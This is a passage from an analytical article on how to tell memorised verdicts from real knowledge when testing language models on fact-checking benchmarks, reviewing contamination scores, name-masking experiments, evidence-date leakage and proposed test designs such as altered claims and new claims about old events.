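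Other comparisons of this kind have produced conflicting results. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on a later set. But Saju and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on claims from after its cutoff (68.6%) than on earlier ones (63.3%), while the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 55%. Quelle and Bovet saw no sudden fall for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the PolitiFact scores that DeVerna and colleagues reported were largely flat from year to year. Fontana, Corso and colleagues found a decline only on true claims, according to a later summary of their 2025 paper, *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*.

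Part of the disagreement probably comes from changes in the claims. If fact-checkers cover more false rumours after the cutoff, a model that tends to answer "false" will score higher on the later claims without knowing more about them. Companies may also have added newer information when they adjusted their models after the main training, as Saju and colleagues and Quelle and Bovet suggest.

Using only claims from after the cutoff, as Pelrine and colleagues did for LIAR-New, makes a model much less likely to remember the verdicts. But it also excludes many of the facts a memory test is supposed to cover.

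### Measuring contamination by the evidence a model can write

Haorui He and colleagues tried a more direct measure in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, published in July 2026. They count a claim as contaminated for a model if the model already knows enough of the evidence that the human fact-checker used. To find out, they compare two articles:

1. They ask the model to write a fact-checking article about the claim, without search.
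2. GPT-4o mini extracts the pieces of evidence from the model's article and from the human fact-checker's.
3. A program pairs pieces from the two articles, using each piece at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

If $E$ is the set of human evidence, $f(\tilde e_i, e_j)$ is the similarity between the model's piece $i$ and the human piece $j$, and $X_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair and 0 otherwise, the contamination score is

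$$s = \frac{1}{|E|}\,\max_X \sum_{i,j} f(\tilde e_i, e_j)\,X_{ij}$$

For example, if the human article has four pieces of evidence and the model's has three, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is their sum, 2.3, divided by 4, or 0.575, so the missing piece lowers the score.

The researchers measured similarity in three ways. METEOR mainly compares words, and they set its threshold at 0.25. The other two measures use small language models to compare meaning, with a threshold of 0.6. The researchers chose that threshold by having two people with training in journalism or fact-checking judge 180 claims. At 0.6, the two measures agreed with them on 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. In the main figures, a claim counts as contaminated only if it passes all three thresholds.

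Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, had used a related method. They checked whether at least one sentence in the model's text followed logically from the human evidence, rather than just vaguely resembling it. On AVeriTeC, seven models produced such a sentence for 37% to 68% of the claims. The researchers were studying systems that use model-written text to improve a search, and the text consistently improved the search only for claims where the model had produced some of the evidence itself.

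He and colleagues applied their measure to 491 AVeriTeC claims, all from October 2020 or earlier, and to 901 English claims from the last three months of 2025. The newer claims had lower scores for all six models, but between 17% and 29% of them still counted as contaminated even though they were newer than all the known cutoffs.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Newer claims flagged as contaminated | Macro-F1 with search, flagged claims | Macro-F1 with search, other claims |
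|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3% | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 57.5 | 47.2 |

(This table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.)

The flagged shares are rough. GPT-4o mini has more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, but it is unlikely to have known more of the evidence, because GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model with a cutoff almost two years later. The gap comes mostly from METEOR, so GPT-4o mini may have just written more like a journalist. The measures also don't check whether the model's evidence is correct, so a sentence with the wrong year can score almost as high as one with the right year.

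### Barron Trump's Senate run

In November 2025, fact-checkers examined a claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. They noted that senators must be at least 30 and that he was born on March 20, 2006. When He and colleagues had a model write its own article, it gave the same birth date and age requirement, and calculated that Barron Trump would be 22 at the end of 2028 and too young to serve until 2036. All six models passed the thresholds on this claim, so the researchers use it as an example of contamination.

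There is no reason to think the models remembered a verdict. They could have learned the birth date and the constitutional rule years earlier, and combining them to judge an unfamiliar claim is a good example of using knowledge. The inference isn't certain, since someone too young to serve could still announce a campaign, but it gives a strong reason to doubt the claim.

The other examples in the study are similar. One is a claim from December 2025 that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The town was Scarborough, and the BBC had reported the story in 2022. Another is the claim that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status.

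He and colleagues' definition suits their purpose, which is to test systems that search for evidence about new events. A model that already has the evidence can skip much of that work. A memory test should keep the flagged claims, because they are the ones on which the model most clearly knows something. The 17% to 29% is therefore not an estimate of how often models remember verdicts.

### Why the flagged claims were easier with search

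The macro-F1 scores in the table come from tests that He and colleagues ran with DEFAME, a system with web search. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) built it to plan searches, read the results and search again if the evidence is insufficient. All six models scored higher on their flagged claims, by 2.2 to 11.3 percentage points, and the drop on the other claims was statistically significant for four of the six. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the others.

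One explanation is that having some of the facts helps a model choose what to search for. He and colleagues classified each change of search query for two of the models and found that both tried fewer new angles on the flagged claims. Gemini 3 Pro tried a new angle 1.22 times per flagged claim, compared with 1.54 times on the others, and Qwen 3.5 did so 0.89 times, compared with 1.24.

The flagged claims may also be easier. Claims about an old law or a widely reported story about a walrus have clear answers that many web pages give. The researchers checked that the two groups were similar in subject and style, and both came from the same three months, which rules out some other explanations. But claims on similar subjects can still differ in difficulty. The 11.3 points are therefore an upper estimate of what prior knowledge added for Gemini 3 Flash, and they are little help in estimating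 its score from memory alone.

On the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model, the best macro-F1 was 55.9, from DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Hiding the names in a claim

In an October 2026 study, Lu and Setiawan tried to detect memory by removing the details that might trigger it. They used software to replace the names, places and dates in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders, then asked Qwen3-14B whether each claim was true or false, without giving it any evidence.

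| Result for Qwen3-14B | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it called true (recall) | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims it called false | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 |

Hiding the names barely affected Qwen's accuracy because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Qwen lost about 240 correct answers on the 819 true claims and gained about 160 on the 1,735 false ones. This left it about as accurate as a program that always answers "false".

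The model's confidence in claims about some well-known events collapsed when names were replaced with general terms. It rated the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 as certainly true, but rated it as certainly false when the sentence said only that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person. (The software had mislabeled COVID-19 as a person.) Lu and Setiawan take this as a sign that the model had been recalling how events turned out.

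The obvious objection is that nobody can check a claim without names. A well-informed person would also have to guess whether "a rapper" is running for president in some country in some year. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from finance. The researchers had GPT-4o mini read company conference calls from after its cutoff and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. The estimates were worse when the researchers hid names and numbers, even though the model couldn't have remembered what happened next. For example, how an announcement of 10,000 layoffs affects that risk depends on whether the company is a struggling retailer or a profitable technology company.

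#### What the control model answers

Lu and Setiawan addressed this objection by repeating the test on GPT-2 XL, an older model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, and so couldn't have included how most of the events turned out. When they removed the names, its recall on true claims rose from 39.4% to 68.6%. A second modern model, phi-4, behaved like Qwen, with recall falling from 27.7% to 3.9%.

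This shows that hiding names doesn't push every model towards "false", but not how much accuracy a modern model loses because it can no longer check the claim. GPT-2 XL was only 60.6% accurate with the names included, worse than always answering "false", so it had little ability that hiding the names could reduce. A better control would be a strong model trained only on text from before 2018, or Qwen tested on claims from after its cutoff.

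Lu and Setiawan also compared true and false claims. Hiding the names lowered Qwen's confidence that a claim was true by an average of 0.279 for true claims and 0.089 for false ones. They argue that a general drift towards "false" would have affected both groups equally. But Qwen's confidence had much less room to fall on the false claims, since it had answered "true" to only 15.4% of them when the names were shown. Hiding the names cut that share to 6.3%, a relative drop of 59%, compared with 69% for the true claims. These relative drops are fairly close, so the comparison is weaker evidence of memory than it first appears.

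Even a perfect control wouldn't distinguish knowing the fact from remembering the verdict. A model that had read news reports about the Russian vaccine but no fact-checks would also need the word "Russia" to answer. Lu and Setiawan count this as leakage because they want to know how a system would have performed on the day of the claim, but in a memory test it would count as knowledge.

They ran into the same overlap when they tried to remove the leakage. They trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal states and shrank its input to limit the information it could use. Going from eight numbers to one cut their measure of leaked outcomes from 0.168 to 0.029, but also lowered macro-F1 from 0.607 to 0.512. Some leakage remained at every setting they tried. For a claim that somebody is running for president, the outcome is also the fact that makes the claim true, so a classifier can't use the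 fact without using the outcome.

### Evidence published after the claim

A test with supplied evidence can give away the outcome in another way, because some of the evidence may be newer than the claim. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen up to five pieces of AVeriTeC's evidence for each of 2,513 claims. Its accuracy was 78.2% when they allowed only evidence that they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% when they allowed everything. The gain of 6.3 points (after rounding) combines two different situations:

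| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |

In the first row, the model went from having no evidence to having some, so the gain doesn't measure hindsight alone. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points in the second row as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because their date filter also removed pages that were old enough but had no reliable date. On QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers, later evidence made almost no difference. Most of those claims had the same five pieces of evidence either way.

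This matters when researchers estimate how much evidence helped by subtracting a memory score from a score with evidence, because some of the help may have come from pages that nobody could have read at the time. It does not directly affect a test from memory.

### Reversed and altered claims

A researcher can separate a remembered verdict from a known fact by changing the claim so that the right answer changes too. For example, Obama's figure of more than three million new jobs in 22 months was accurate, and a false version could say more than four million. A model that knows the figure should accept the original and reject the altered version, while a model that only associates the sentence with a favourable rating, or judges by style, will tend to accept both.

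The test should give a point only when the model answers correctly for both versions of a claim. Random guessing then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%, and a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets no points. Researchers would have to recover the original claims before they could use the corrected claims in VeriTaS this way.

Changing a number in a claim is usually better than adding "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that both open and commercial models perform poorly on negated questions, so a wrong answer to a negated claim may have nothing to do with memory. Changing a name is also risky. In *When the Text Is Silent*, models labeled 5% to 20% of invented people as known and mistook 66% to 95% of slightly altered famous names for the originals.

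A model can also recognize altered claims by their length or wording. *CaseFacts* (2026), a test about court decisions, used a language model to write false versions of true legal claims. The first versions were long, at about 212 characters, and full of conditions beginning with words like "unless", so a model could have spotted them without knowing any law. A second round of rewriting cut the average to 108 characters and brought the style closer to that of the true claims.

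Rewording a claim without changing its answer is a weaker test, but it is easy to add. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a set of exam questions, and most of the six models lost accuracy when the questions were reworded or asked indirectly. The largest drops, in law and ethics, were 20 percentage points. But indirect questions are harder in themselves, so a drop doesn't prove the model had memorised the original.

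### Matched facts that nobody fact-checked

Researchers could also test a model on claims that resemble the fact-checked ones but have no published verdict. For each rated claim about a state's unemployment, they could use the same official table to write a claim about another state of similar size in the same year. If the model does better on the rated claims, the verdicts may have helped.

Remembered verdicts may not be the only reason a model does better on rated claims, because fact-checkers choose prominent claims, and the facts behind them get more news coverage. Claims from after the cutoff can help correct for other differences between the rated and matched claims, such as wording. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the rated claims and 72% of the matched ones before its cutoff, and on 60% and 58% after it. The advantage on rated claims falls from eight points to two. Those two points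 can't come from memory, so at most about six of the eight come from remembered verdicts and extra news coverage. Choosing facts with similar amounts of coverage would narrow this down further.

Nobody seems to have run this test on political claims. Its main drawback is that someone has to establish the answers for the unrated facts, which is easy for official statistics but much harder for a claim about what a politician did or meant.

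### Separate questions about the facts

For claims with several parts, a researcher can ask about the facts directly. The Boeing claim would need questions such as these:

- What did the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel do about Boeing in April 2011?
- Did the case ever reach the board members?
- Who appointed the general counsel?
- Does the president direct the board's decisions in individual cases?

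Each question should go into a new conversation, so that an earlier answer can't help with a later one. Open questions are better than yes-or-no questions because they are harder to guess. Combining the answers with the model's rating gives a much clearer result than the rating alone:

| | Gets the facts right | Gets the facts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives PolitiFact's rating | Probably knows the case | Probably remembers the rating or guesses |
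| Gives another rating | Knows the case but weighs it differently | Shows no sign of knowing the case |

The lower left cell is especially useful, since an ordinary test would count a model in that cell as ignorant. In the upper left cell, we can't be sure the model worked out its rating from the facts, because it can know them and still take the rating from memory. This hardly matters for measuring knowledge, as the answers about the facts already show what the model knows.

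This method works best when the fact-check rests on a few definite facts. It is less suitable for a viral rumour, where the only relevant fact may be that nobody has found any evidence.

### New claims about old events

The claims about Barron Trump and the walrus point to what may be the most practical design. They appeared after the models' known cutoffs, but the facts needed to judge them are older. A model could know those facts without having seen the new fact-check. Together with ordinary old and new claims, such cases allow a comparison that VeriTaS's two groups of claims can't provide:

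| Type of claim | Could the model know the facts? | Could it remember the verdict? | Could it guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old claim about an old event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New claim about an old event | Yes | No | Yes |
| New claim about a new event | No | No | Yes |

If the groups are otherwise similar, the difference between the last two rows estimates the value of knowing the facts, and the difference between the first two estimates the value of remembering verdicts. The last row measures guessing, including guesses based on general knowledge.

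A researcher has to choose the middle group by the date of the facts, without looking at what the model can write about them. Using the claims that He and colleagues flagged would be circular, because they flagged those claims for containing evidence that the model could produce. Existing datasets may contain suitable cases. Braun and colleagues collected 300 claims that fact-checkers covered after GPT-4o's cutoff and noted that some may concern earlier events.

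The main danger is that rumours come back. A claim from 2025 may repeat one that another fact-checker rated in 2021, in which case the model could remember the earlier verdict. Before using a claim, the researcher should search for older fact-checks in every language the model was likely trained on. Writing new claims about old events avoids most of this problem, but then the test no longer uses claims that politicians and other people actually made.
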